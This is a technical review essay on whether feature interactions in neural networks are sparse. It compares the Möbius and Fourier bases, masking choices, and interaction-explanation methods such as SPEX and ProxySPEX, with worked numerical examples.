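# Are Feature Interactions Sparse? The Evidence from Data and Trained Models, and How to Test the Assumption

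## What feature interactions are and what it means for them to be sparse

A feature interaction is the part of a model's output that depends on several input features jointly and cannot be written as a sum of their separate effects. The features may be the words of a review, the patches of an image or the columns of a table. The idea comes from the statistics of field trials. *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Enouen and Liu, 2026) traces it to Ronald Fisher's 1925 analysis of variance and to John Tukey, who identified non-additivity as the mark of an interaction in 1949. Because trials were expensive, experimenters often ignored interactions among three or more factors, or assumed they were zero, to reduce the number of runs.

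People who explain neural networks now make a similar assumption on a much larger scale. An input with n features has 2ⁿ subsets, and each subset could have its own interaction. For 100 words, that is about 10³⁰ possible interactions. Nobody can list the important ones unless nearly all the others are negligible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that explains outputs on inputs of up to about 1,000 features with a short list of interactions. The paper calls sparsity of this kind "common in real-world data". Whether that is true depends a good deal on how sparsity is defined.

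### From masked inputs to coefficients

Researchers measure feature interactions by masking an input, which means replacing some of its features with a neutral value. Kang and colleagues, for example, replace words with an "unknown word" token and blur the cells of an image. For a fixed input, the model's output then depends only on which features remain. This relationship is called the value function, v(S), where S is the set of features kept. Its value must be a single number, so the researcher has to choose how to score the output. For film reviews, Kang and colleagues use the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the class "positive". For generated answers, they use a score for how readily the model would still produce its original answer from the masked text.

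The order of an interaction is the number of features in it. Two common methods assign a coefficient to every subset of features, and both reproduce the value function exactly with all 2ⁿ terms.

The Möbius coefficient, which game theorists know as the Harsanyi dividend, is what remains of the output on S after one subtracts everything that smaller sets contribute:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}I(T).$$

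The second formula inverts the first: it gives the output on a masked input as the sum of the coefficients of all sets with no masked members. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) therefore interpret each coefficient as an AND, because masking any member of the set removes the whole term from the sum.

The Fourier coefficient rests on parity (XOR) instead:

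$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

A Fourier term never drops out. It adds F(T) when the mask keeps an even number of the features in T, and subtracts it when the number is odd. (Kang and colleagues use S for the masked features in one place and for the kept ones in another. Swapping the two flips the sign of every odd-order Fourier coefficient and leaves its size alone.)

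Their running example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a sentiment model returns 0 when "never" and "fails" are both missing, −1 with "never" but not "fails", −2 with "fails" but not "never", and +2 with both, while the other words stay in place. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Set of words | Output when exactly these are kept | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
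|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "fails" | −2 | −2 | −0.25 |
| both | +2 | 5 | 1.25 |

For the pair, the Möbius coefficient is 2 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 5, and the Fourier coefficient is (0 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.25. Each word alone lowers the score, but together they raise it by 2, which is 5 more than the sum of their separate effects (−3).

A list of single-word scores hides this. The Shapley value, the most popular such score, divides each Möbius coefficient equally among the words in it, so "never" gets −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 and "fails" gets −2 + 2.5 = 0.5, both positive. Kang and colleagues criticize real attribution methods for the same reason: they credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the positive reading depends on both words appearing together.

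Each set of coefficients can be converted into the other. The Möbius coefficient of S equals (−2) to the power |S|, times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of S and every other set that contains it. For the pair, that is 4 × 1.25 = 5. A few nonzero coefficients in one basis can become many in the other, so a function may be sparse in only one of them.

In return, the Fourier form divides the variance of v among its terms. By Parseval's identity, which the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derive, the squared coefficients add up to the average of v² over all masks. Without the constant term, they add up to the variance, which in the example is 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 1.5625 = 2.1875. The two single-word terms contribute 0.625, about 29%, and the pair contributes the other 71%.

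Those shares lead directly to the usual score for an explanation. Call the short formula that a method fits to the value function a surrogate, v̂. Its faithfulness is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_S(\hat v(S)-v(S))^2}{\sum_S(v(S)-\bar v)^2},$$

where v̄ is the mean output over all masks. The best surrogate without an interaction term misses each of the four outputs above by 1.25 and gets an R² of 0.29. Constant, "never" and the pair together reach 0.97. An R² below zero is possible too, and means that the mean alone would have predicted better; Kang and colleagues found an average of −17.31 for SHAP, a method built on the Shapley value, on their longest reviews.

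Summing over all 2ⁿ masks is infeasible when the number of features n is large, so Kang and colleagues estimate R² from 10,000 random masks per input, each keeping every feature with probability one half. For a text of 100 words, about 96% of these masks keep between 40 and 60 words, and only one of the 2ⁿ possible masks leaves the text intact. A high R² therefore describes how the model treats text with about half its words removed.

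### The same split for numeric data

For numeric features, statisticians use the functional ANOVA, which writes a function as a constant, plus one function of each feature, plus one function of each pair, and so on up to all features at once. When the features are statistically independent, the component for a set S has the form of a Möbius coefficient, with an average in place of a masked output:

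$$f_S(X_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_T].$$

The components are then uncorrelated, and the variance of the output is the sum of their variances. This gives an exact meaning to the statement that a pair of columns accounts for 8% of the variance. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that if masking means averaging over the missing features, the Möbius coefficient of a set of features at a given input equals that set's ANOVA component at that input.

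The Fourier expansion of a value function is a functional ANOVA whose features are the on-off choices of the mask. Since the researcher draws those choices by independent coin flips, the variance always splits into a sum over the terms of the expansion. This is the variance across masks of one input, whereas an ANOVA of a table measures variance across records.

Features in real data are seldom independent; income, for example, is correlated with education. The components of the decomposition can then be correlated too, so their variances may not add up to the total variance. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, use the standard fix, which only requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its features. The decomposition remains unique under mild conditions. In their experiments, single features and pairs were often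 enough to capture most of the variance in a model's output. This result is about the order of interactions and leaves open how many of the pairs matter.

### Four properties that share one name

The literature uses "sparse" for several things that can come apart.

In the strictest sense, a function is sparse if only a few of its coefficients are non-zero. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses this definition, called k-sparsity, to build synthetic test functions from k randomly chosen subsets of at most three features. This definition suits synthetic tests better than trained networks, whose coefficients will almost never be exactly zero. The "never fails" example is not sparse in this sense, because all four of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero.

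A weaker and more useful condition is that a few coefficients account for most of the variance. *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs* (2021) gives the definition used by theorists of Boolean functions, in which a function is ε-concentrated on M coefficients if the squares of all the others sum to at most ε. If the absolute values of the coefficients sum to L, then L²/ε coefficients are enough, because at most that many have absolute value ε/L or more, and the squares of the rest sum to at most (ε/L) × L = ε. An explanation that lists only a few coefficients needs concentration because it bounds the error from omitting the rest.

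A count of salient interactions can mislead if it is reported without the error left when all other interactions are dropped. Suppose a function of 20 features has one Fourier coefficient of 1 and about a million others of 0.01 each. Ren and colleagues count an interaction as salient if its Möbius coefficient exceeds 5% of the largest. By the same threshold, only one of these Fourier coefficients is salient. But the squares of the small coefficients sum to about 105, so the salient one carries less than 1% of the variance. The rest of the function's output is a dense remainder, spread over so many interactions that no short list captures it.

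Percentages are no more reliable, because the denominator is 2ⁿ, the number of possible coefficients. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, Kang and colleagues report surrogates with 82 coefficients on average, roughly 10⁻³⁰² of those possible. Any 82 coefficients would give a fraction that small, so the informative number is the surrogates' R², which was 0.71. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, the surrogates had 370 coefficients, 37% of the total, and R² rounded to 1.00.

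Sparsity is different from low order, which means that the large coefficients belong to small sets of features. A low-order function need not be sparse, because small sets are numerous. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If all 4,950 pairs have Fourier coefficients of equal size and all other coefficients are zero, the function has order two, but any 200 of the pairs account for only 4% of its variance. Conversely, the parity of all 100 features is as sparse as a function can be, because it is a single Fourier term, but that term has order 100, so a search limited to small sets would never find it.

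Hierarchy, which statisticians call heredity, means that a large interaction comes with large interactions on its subsets. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures it with the Direct Subset Rate. One takes the k feature sets with the largest Fourier coefficients, removes one feature at a time from each, and records how often the reduced set is also among the k. Suppose the top four are the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Removing feature 3 from the pair leaves {1}, which is among the four, but removing feature 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The pair scores one half, the other three sets score one, and the rate is their average, 7/8. A function can be sparse without being hierarchical, and the reverse. The parity of 100 features has only one nonzero coefficient and no hierarchy, while a function with equal coefficients on every subset has perfect hierarchy and is as far from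 sparse as possible.

An experiment may find that pairwise interactions are sufficient, or that three-way interactions occur alongside the pairwise interactions among the same features. Neither result shows that a list of 50 interactions is enough.

### Where the sparsity might lie

Kang and colleagues describe what is sparse in three ways. In the abstract, they write that sparsity is common in data. In setting up the problem, they write that it "commonly occurs in real-world data and models". When they define the term, they apply it to value functions based on deep learning. These are separate claims about how features and outcomes relate in the world, the function a model has learned, and how that model responds when someone deletes parts of its input.

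The dispute over Shapley values involves a similar division between the model and the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two applied cases to argue that neither of the main ways of removing a feature is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data. Enouen and Liu blame many unnecessary debates on confusion between the two. For sparsity, we also have to separate a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs from its behaviour on masked ones, because the first does not determine the second.

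The interactions in a model can differ from those in the world. If an outcome depends on whether exactly one of two switches is on, the world contains an interaction, but a purely additive model trained on it will contain none. An overfitted model can contain thousands of interactions that don't exist in the world. When columns are redundant, models that fit the data equally well can also contain different interactions. Suppose two columns, A and B, hold the same 0 or 1 in every record. A model that returns A and a model that returns A × B will agree on every record, but the first has a single main effect and the second has a single pairwise interaction. If we take a record with ones in both columns and mask B by setting it to 0, the first model still returns 1 and the second returns 0. More data of this kind can't distinguish the two models, and masking does so only by testing them on a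 record that never occurs.

The masked response also differs from the model itself, in ways that depend on how features are masked. Replacing the masked features with a fixed baseline, or with values drawn independently of the kept features, gives the model combinations that may never have appeared in its training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as an out-of-distribution problem. The alternative is to draw the masked features from their distribution given the kept ones, which stays close to real data but lets correlations in the data affect the coefficients.

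Conditional masking can produce an interaction even when the model has none. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. At the input (1, 1), baseline masking at zero gives each feature an effect of 1 and the pair an interaction of 0. Under conditional masking, if only x₁ = 1 is known, the expected value of x₂ is 0.5, so the output is 1.5. The output is also 1.5 if only x₂ = 1 is known. The full output is 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. This follows from the general formula that Fumagalli and colleagues give for linear functions of correlated normal features.

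Specialists disagree about which masking to prefer. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend masking that ignores correlations for almost all uses, on the grounds that conditional masking conflates association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that ignoring correlations means evaluating the model on inputs that never occur in the data, and Enouen and Liu firmly agree with them when features are correlated. The choice affects how sparse interactions appear, because masking that ignores correlations can expose interactions that the model would never use in practice, while conditional masking can create interactions that the model does not contain.

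Most of the direct evidence on neural networks concerns masked responses. For example, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pools the interactions extracted from 20 randomly chosen inputs for each pairing of language model and dataset, finds most of them near zero, and concludes that interactions are highly sparse in practice. The theorem of Ren and colleagues also assumes conditions on the masked response, including that a classifier's confidence does not fall sharply when parts of the input are missing. To draw conclusions about film reviews from such results, one would need to know that the model treats a half-deleted review much as it treats a whole one and combines words as readers do.

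## How explanation methods use sparsity, and what they return when it is absent

Running a model on one masked input gives one of the 2ⁿ values of v(S). Without an assumption about how these values are related, even a million of them for a long text put no constraint on the rest. Explanation methods therefore assume that the spectrum is sparse, low-order or hierarchical. They return a list of interactions whether or not the assumption holds, and when it is false, the contents of the list depend on the algorithm.

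### Penalised regression over small sets

The most direct method sets a maximum order d, treats every set of up to d features as a candidate, and fits all the candidates' coefficients at once with a penalty on their absolute size. Statisticians call this kind of regression the LASSO. In the Fourier basis, with m masks, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{S}\Big(v(S)-\sum_{|T|\le d}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\hat F(T)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{|T|\le d}|\hat F(T)|.$$

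The penalty λ pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. If the fit used all 2ⁿ masks, it would set coefficients smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero and move the rest towards zero by λ/2. In the "never fails" example, λ = 0.6 removes the coefficient of "fails" (−0.25) and shrinks the pair's from 1.25 to 0.95. Kang and colleagues choose λ by five-fold cross-validation. They fit on four fifths of the masks and test on the remaining fifth, repeat this until each fifth has been the test set, and keep the λ that predicts best.

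Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the number of masks should grow with the number of true terms times the logarithm of the number of candidates. Butler and colleagues apply this rule by assuming that the number of true terms is proportional to n, the number of features. There are roughly nᵈ candidates, whose logarithm is d log n, so they draw α·n·log₂n masks with α between 2 and 8, or about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 features. They present the rule as a heuristic because the theorems behind it do not directly apply.

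The number of masks needed rises only slowly as candidates are added, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. A hundred features have 5,051 sets of up to two members and about 79 million sets of up to five, but the natural logarithm only rises from 8.5 to 18.2. The computation, however, becomes unmanageable, because the regression needs a column for every candidate. On film reviews, Kang and colleagues could run regressions of this kind at order four only for texts of up to 15 words, at order three up to 31 words and at order two up to 63. They recommend enumeration where it is feasible. A LASSO in the Fourier basis was typically more faithful than the same kind of regression on AND terms, and they suggest that a refined SPEX would use the Fourier LASSO for small problems.

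The number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of true terms. The earlier function of 20 features has one Fourier coefficient of 1 and about a million of 0.01. If the small ones have random signs, their combined variance is about 105, and a simple estimate of any one coefficient from 2,000 random masks has a standard error of about √(105/2,000) = 0.23. There are 21,700 candidates of order five or less, so chance alone pushes the largest estimate close to 1, and the one large interaction no longer stands out. Cross-validation tends to select a heavy penalty on such data, because most of the fitted terms don't predict the outputs on held-out masks, and the analyst gets a short list of terms, just as for a sparse function.

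### How SPEX searches without enumerating

SPEX avoids the long list of candidates by choosing its masks so that the outputs have a structure it can decode. The method has four steps.

The first step sorts the coefficients into bins. SPEX gives each feature a random code of b bits; in the main experiments b is 8. A set of features then has a code too, which is the XOR of its members' codes. The algorithm runs the model on 256 masks, one for each 8-bit string, and keeps a feature in a given mask when its code and the string share an odd number of ones. On these 256 masks, two sets with the same code have identical Fourier terms. A small Fourier transform of the 256 outputs therefore gives 256 sums, each adding up all coefficients with one code:

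$$U(j)=\sum_{T:\ \mathrm{code}(T)=j}F(T).$$

With 100 features, each bin holds 2⁹² coefficients, about 5 × 10²⁷. If the spectrum is sparse, nearly all of these are close to zero and many bins contain just one large coefficient. Some large coefficients still collide. If the codes had only two bits, with 01 for "never", 10 for "fails" and 11 for "impress", the pair "never fails" would have the code 11 and share a bin with the single word "impress".

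The second step identifies the set a large coefficient belongs to. SPEX repeats the 256 runs but flips a fixed group of features in every mask, so that kept features in the group become masked and masked ones become kept. A coefficient F(T) keeps its sign if the group shares an even number of features with T, and changes sign otherwise. For a text of 100 words, 40 such groups give T a signature of 40 signs.

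Other coefficients in the bin can corrupt some of the signs, so Kang and colleagues take the groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. A standard decoder recovers T as long as the number of features in T plus the number of wrong signs is at most t, which they set to 5. It can therefore tolerate three wrong signs when T is a pair, but none when T has five features. Their more refined decoder also tries reversing the least certain signs, which lets it tolerate more errors. Even so, setting t to 5 limits SPEX to finding interactions of up to about five features. Kang and colleagues chose this value because most of the interactions they saw had fewer than five.

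In the third step, SPEX accepts a decoded set only if the set has the code of the bin it came from and the correlation between its signature and the bin's values exceeds 0.9. If two coefficients of equal size fall in one bin, each would typically reach a correlation of about 0.71, so SPEX would reject both.

The fourth step is subtraction. SPEX runs the whole procedure with three independent sets of codes. When it finds a coefficient in one hashing, it subtracts that coefficient from the corresponding bins in all three. A bin that held two large coefficients may then hold only one, which the decoder can read. SPEX repeats this process, called message passing, until it finds no new coefficients.

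The number of model calls follows from the design. For 100 words it is 3 hashings × 256 masks × 41 versions (the original and 40 flipped ones), or 31,488. Kang and colleagues give the counts for other settings:

| Number of features | 16 bins (b = 4) | 64 bins (b = 6) | 256 bins (b = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 12–36 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 93–215 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
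| 467–973 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

Longer inputs require few extra samples, since the signature only needs a few more signs. Adding bins requires many more, and the number of bins has to keep pace with the number of sizeable coefficients. A text of 11 words has only 2,048 possible masks, fewer than the sampling budget, so a near-perfect fit at that length is little evidence of sparsity.

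No theorem guarantees how many interactions SPEX recovers. Kang and colleagues adapted it from a 2014 algorithm, whose original version failed on every problem in their paper. They left the theoretical analysis of their version to later work.

### What SPEX returns for a dense function

If a function has s sizeable coefficients and they fall into 256 bins at random, the chance that a given one is alone in its bin is

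$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{256}\right)^{s-1}.$$

For 100 coefficients this is 68%, and for 1,000 it is 2%. Three hashings and repeated subtraction improve the odds, but only up to a point. The table below assumes ideal conditions, in which all s coefficients have equal size and order five or less, all other coefficients are zero, and the decoder reads every bin that holds a single coefficient. The number of coefficients found comes from a standard recursion for this kind of subtraction, where x is the chance that a coefficient remains hidden in two given hashings. The recursion starts at x = 1 and replaces x with (1 − e^(−sx/256))² until it settles. The share found is then 1 − x^(3/2).

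| Sizeable coefficients | Alone in its bin, one hashing | Found after subtraction | Share of variance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | all | 100% |
| 500 | 14% | all or nearly all | about 100% |
| 700 | 6.5% | about 220 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 2% | about 70 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 0.04% | 2 or 3 | 0.1% |

Recovery collapses at around 630 coefficients. Above that, too few bins contain a single coefficient for the subtraction to start. Unresolved bins add nothing to the output, so the list gets shorter as the function gets denser. A function with 1,000 equal interactions yields about 70 terms, fewer than a function with 100. Those terms are mostly genuine, because SPEX's checks reject most false ones. A reader who sees only the list cannot tell that it omits 93% of the variance, but an R² measured on fresh masks would show this.

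In real spectra the coefficients differ in size, which makes the largest easier to detect, but many tiny ones can still hide a large one. In the 20-feature example, each bin holds 4,096 coefficients. The small ones in a bin add up to a random value with a standard deviation of 0.64, which lowers the expected correlation for the coefficient of 1 to about 0.84. That is below the threshold, so SPEX would usually discard the only salient interaction and could return nothing.

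Kang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that "without an underlying sparse structure, SPEX can fail." It can also fail when the function is sparse but the budget is too small. Butler and colleagues gave SPEX 8·n·log₂n masks on four tasks and tested how well it identified the features whose removal changes the output most. It beat a LASSO restricted to single features only on film reviews, which they attribute to the number of masks. For 100 features, this budget allows about 32 bins, and with 100 sizeable coefficients only about 4% would be alone in a bin.

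Agreement with human judgement is weaker evidence that SPEX finds the right interactions than it seems. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's ten strongest interactions with the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. The score is the average fraction of an interaction's members that the annotators had marked, so a list of single marked sentences would score perfectly without containing any interaction. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) similarly objects that the annotations form a flat set, while SPEX returns logical combinations.

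### ProxySPEX and the limits of trees

ProxySPEX replaces SPEX's designed masks with random ones and its decoder with gradient-boosted trees. A boosted model is a sum of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The trees learn to predict the language model's output from the mask's on-off pattern. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations.

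They then compute the Fourier coefficients from the trees, starting at the leaves. A leaf is a constant. At a split on feature i, the algorithm combines the coefficients from the branch where i is missing with those from the branch where i is present. For each set of features, half the sum of its two coefficients is the set's new coefficient, and half their difference is the coefficient of that set with i added. A tree that splits first on "never" and then on "fails" reproduces the earlier example. The branch without "never" has leaves 0 and −2, which give a constant of −1 and a coefficient of 1 for "fails". The branch with "never" has leaves −1 and 2, which give 0.5 and −1.5. Combining them gives (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 for "fails" and (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25 for the pair.

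The procedure also limits how many coefficients a tree can have. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, and the path to each leaf uses at most d features, which have 2ᵈ subsets. So N trees have at most about N·4ᵈ non-zero coefficients, all of order d or lower. Butler and colleagues tried between 500 and 5,000 trees, with depth limits of 3 and 5 and with no limit. Five hundred trees of depth 3 have at most 32,000 non-zero coefficients, however long the text is and even if the trees are fitted to random numbers.

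Butler and colleagues then make a second cut by keeping only the largest coefficients, which they sometimes re-estimate by regression on the original outputs. They found that about 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on film reviews and image captions. This shows that the trees compress well, since it compares them with a shortened version of themselves. The language model may have more than 200 large coefficients, because the comparison leaves out any variance that the trees failed to learn.

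What the trees can learn depends on hierarchy as well as sparsity. A tree grows greedily, using the split at each step that most reduces the error by itself. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Splitting on either word alone leaves an average of one half on both sides, so neither split reduces the error and the algorithm has no basis for choosing one. If one of the words also has an effect of its own, splitting on it does reduce the error, and a later split on the other word can then capture the interaction.

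Butler and colleagues tested this with two synthetic functions, each built from ten random sets of five features. One had coefficients on only those ten sets. The other also had coefficients on all their subsets, for roughly 300 terms in total. Boosted trees far outperformed a LASSO, random forests and small neural networks on the function with all the subsets, but struggled on the ten-term function, even though it is much sparser. Butler and colleagues warn that when the trees are not faithful to the model, the interactions they yield may not represent its reasoning.

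### Successors in 2026

A method that reads interactions from a substitute model inherits the substitute's errors. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) objects that ProxySPEX, even with perfect extraction, would return the interactions of its substitute trees instead of the model's. It also argues that ProxySPEX's cut-off is too aggressive. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, calculates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which average the joint effect of a set of features over the possible subsets of the other features. ProxySHAP writes the value function as v = v̂ + (v − v̂), computes the interactions of the trees v̂ exactly, and estimates those of the residual v − v̂ from the masks already collected.

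The correction removes the bias in principle but is often too noisy to use. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2 among n features, the bound on its variance grows like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks. With 100 features and order three, keeping this bound small would require well over 10,000 masks. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. The correction also gives nearly every set a non-zero value, so the output is no longer sparse. Users can choose between a sparse but biased version that handles more than 1,000 features and a consistent version that needs more computation as the number of possible interactions grows.

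In the sparse version, two features can interact only if they appear on the same path from the root of a tree to a leaf. A tree of depth 3 has seven splits, and at most ten pairs of them share a path. Thies and colleagues recommend 2,000 such trees for large problems, which allows at most 20,000 pairs of features to interact. Their largest dataset has 1,776 columns and about 1.6 million pairs, so almost 99% of the pairs are set to zero whatever the data. ProxySHAP had the lowest error across a benchmark of 54 datasets, but for most tables with more than 25 columns, the model being explained was itself a set of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues concede that this may favour their approach, though it kept its advantage on other kinds of models.

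Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use ProxySPEX only to select candidate terms. Their method, OddSHAP, estimates ordinary Shapley values, which depend only on Fourier coefficients of odd order. It takes the largest odd-order terms from ProxySPEX's trees and refits them to the model's real outputs. OddSHAP fits one term for every ten masks, including the single-feature terms, so with 10,000 masks and 60 features it fits 940 interactions, whatever the model. With about that many interactions, the error was at most a sixth of the error without interactions on every function they tested. With many more terms, overfitting began to increase the error again.

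In one case in their benchmark, Shapley values taken directly from the trees were less accurate than those from a regression without any interactions. On a sentiment model with 14 words and 1,440 masks, the mean squared error was 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the trees, 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the regression, and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for OddSHAP.

One method in the benchmark assumes that all interactions of order five and above are exactly zero. For boosted trees on a table of cancer diagnoses, it had the lowest error of all methods, 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. On the sentiment model its error was 1.6 × 10⁻³, about 20 times that of the regression without interactions, and it also did badly on an image classifier. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions of order five and above are largely negligible in tree models but remain active in deep networks. This is compatible with a high R² for low-order surrogates on half-masked text,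 because Shapley values give much more weight to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Interactions above order five are a problem for SPEX, because its decoder at t = 5 cannot identify a set of six or more features, however large the set's coefficient.

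## How the choice of basis, mask and output scale decides whether a function looks sparse

SPEX and ProxySPEX look for a short list of Fourier coefficients. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which includes Ren and colleagues, counts Möbius coefficients or a mixture of AND and OR terms. Both report sparse interactions, but a function can be sparse by one count and dense by the other. Whether it looks sparse also depends on the value that replaces a masked feature, what the researcher treats as one feature, the scale of the output, and which masks are used to compute the error.

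### Three functions of ten features

Ten features have 1,024 masks, and a function of them has 1,024 coefficients in either basis.

The AND function of ten features returns 1 when all ten are kept and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero Möbius coefficient is 1, on the full set. Each Fourier coefficient is a signed average of the output over all 1,024 masks. Only one mask gives a non-zero output, so each of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients is 1/1,024 or −1/1,024.

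The OR of ten features is 1 unless all ten are masked. Writing an OR as a sum of ANDs requires a correction for every overlap. For two features the sum is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and for ten it has a term with coefficient 1 or −1 for each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of features.

Parity returns 1 when the number of kept features is even and −1 when it is odd. It is a single Fourier term, but in the Möbius formula the alternating signs match the alternating outputs, so nothing cancels and the coefficient of a set S has size 2 to the power |S|. With ten features, the coefficients' absolute values add up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, even though the output never exceeds 1.

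| Function | Non-zero Möbius coefficients | Non-zero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, of size 1 | 1,024, each of size 1/1,024 |
| OR | 1,023, each of size 1 | a constant of 1,023/1,024 and 1,023 others of size 1/1,024 |
| Parity | 1,024, with sizes from 1 to 1,024 | 1, of size 1 |

Whether a function is sparse therefore depends on the basis. Ren and colleagues list parity and high-order ORs among the cases in which a network's interactions are not sparse, but for parity this is true only of the Möbius coefficients.

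The OR function also shows that the measure of error matters. Its Fourier constant alone is almost exactly right on 1,023 of the 1,024 masks, with a mean squared error below 0.001. But its R² is zero, because a constant explains none of the variance.

Switching between the Fourier and Möbius bases adds fewer terms when each interaction involves few features. An AND of k features has 2ᵏ nonzero Fourier coefficients, and a parity of k features has 2ᵏ nonzero Möbius coefficients. Fifty pairwise terms in one basis therefore become at most 200 terms in the other, while fifty five-way terms can become 1,600.

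Functions from practical problems can also be sparser in one basis than in another. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) used a basis in which a term counts only when every member of its set is absent. The ten-feature OR has two non-zero coefficients in this basis. A function for choosing facility locations in water networks was sparse in this basis and dense in the ordinary Fourier basis. In an auction task, where the function gives a bidder's valuation of each bundle of goods, the new basis needed half as many coefficients. One reason is that some goods are substitutes. A laptop and a tablet meet some of the same needs, so either one provides much of the value of owning both, and the valuation is close to an OR.

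### Small irregularities in the output

Suppose each output has an independent error with variance σ². A Möbius coefficient of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so its error has variance 2ᵏσ², as Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*. With n features, a Fourier coefficient averages all 2ⁿ outputs, so its error has variance σ²/2ⁿ. For ten features and σ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.003 for every Fourier coefficient, while for a Möbius coefficient it is 0.2 at order two, 0.57 at order five and 3.2 at order ten.

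A network normally gives the same output for the same masked text, so "error" here means small irregularities in its output for particular masks. These can make a Möbius spectrum look dense and high-order even if the function is otherwise simple. Two functions of ten features whose outputs never differ by more than 0.02 can differ by 1,024 × 0.02, or about 20, in their order-ten Möbius coefficient. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis for this reason. They report that an earlier algorithm for sparse Möbius spectra fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise.

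The Fourier basis doesn't help with an AND of all ten features, though. Each Fourier coefficient is 1/1,024, with a standard error of σ/32. The only nonzero Möbius coefficient is 1, with a standard error of 32σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 1/(32σ) in both bases.

### Allowing both AND and OR terms

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) deals with the OR problem by giving each set two coefficients. The second belongs to an OR term, which counts when at least one member of the set is kept. In the paper's example, a film review contains "boring" and "disappointing", and either word is enough to lower the score.

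The method splits the value function into two parts, with a free number γ for every mask:

$$v_{\text{and}}(S)=\tfrac12 v(S)+\gamma_S,\qquad v_{\text{or}}(S)=\tfrac12 v(S)-\gamma_S.$$

The AND coefficients are the Möbius coefficients of the first part. The OR coefficients of non-empty sets come from the second part by the same formula, with the roles of masked and kept features exchanged and the sign reversed:

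$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v_{\text{or}}(N\setminus T),$$

where N is the set of all features. Apart from the sign, these are the coefficients that Wendler and colleagues use. The two parts add up to v whatever the values of γ, so the outputs alone cannot determine the split. With ten features there are about 2,048 coefficients for 1,024 outputs. Li and Zhang choose the values of γ that minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours a short list.

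There is a good case for including OR terms. If a network recognises the sky from any one of ten blue patches, a Möbius analysis yields 1,023 interactions where a person would see one rule. Chen and colleagues give a smaller example, the function x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ or x₅), which has four terms if ORs are allowed and six if only ANDs are. However, OR terms do not make every function sparse. For the parity of ten features, the absolute values of the AND and OR coefficients on the full set must still sum to at least 1,024, and other large terms must cancel most of their effect.

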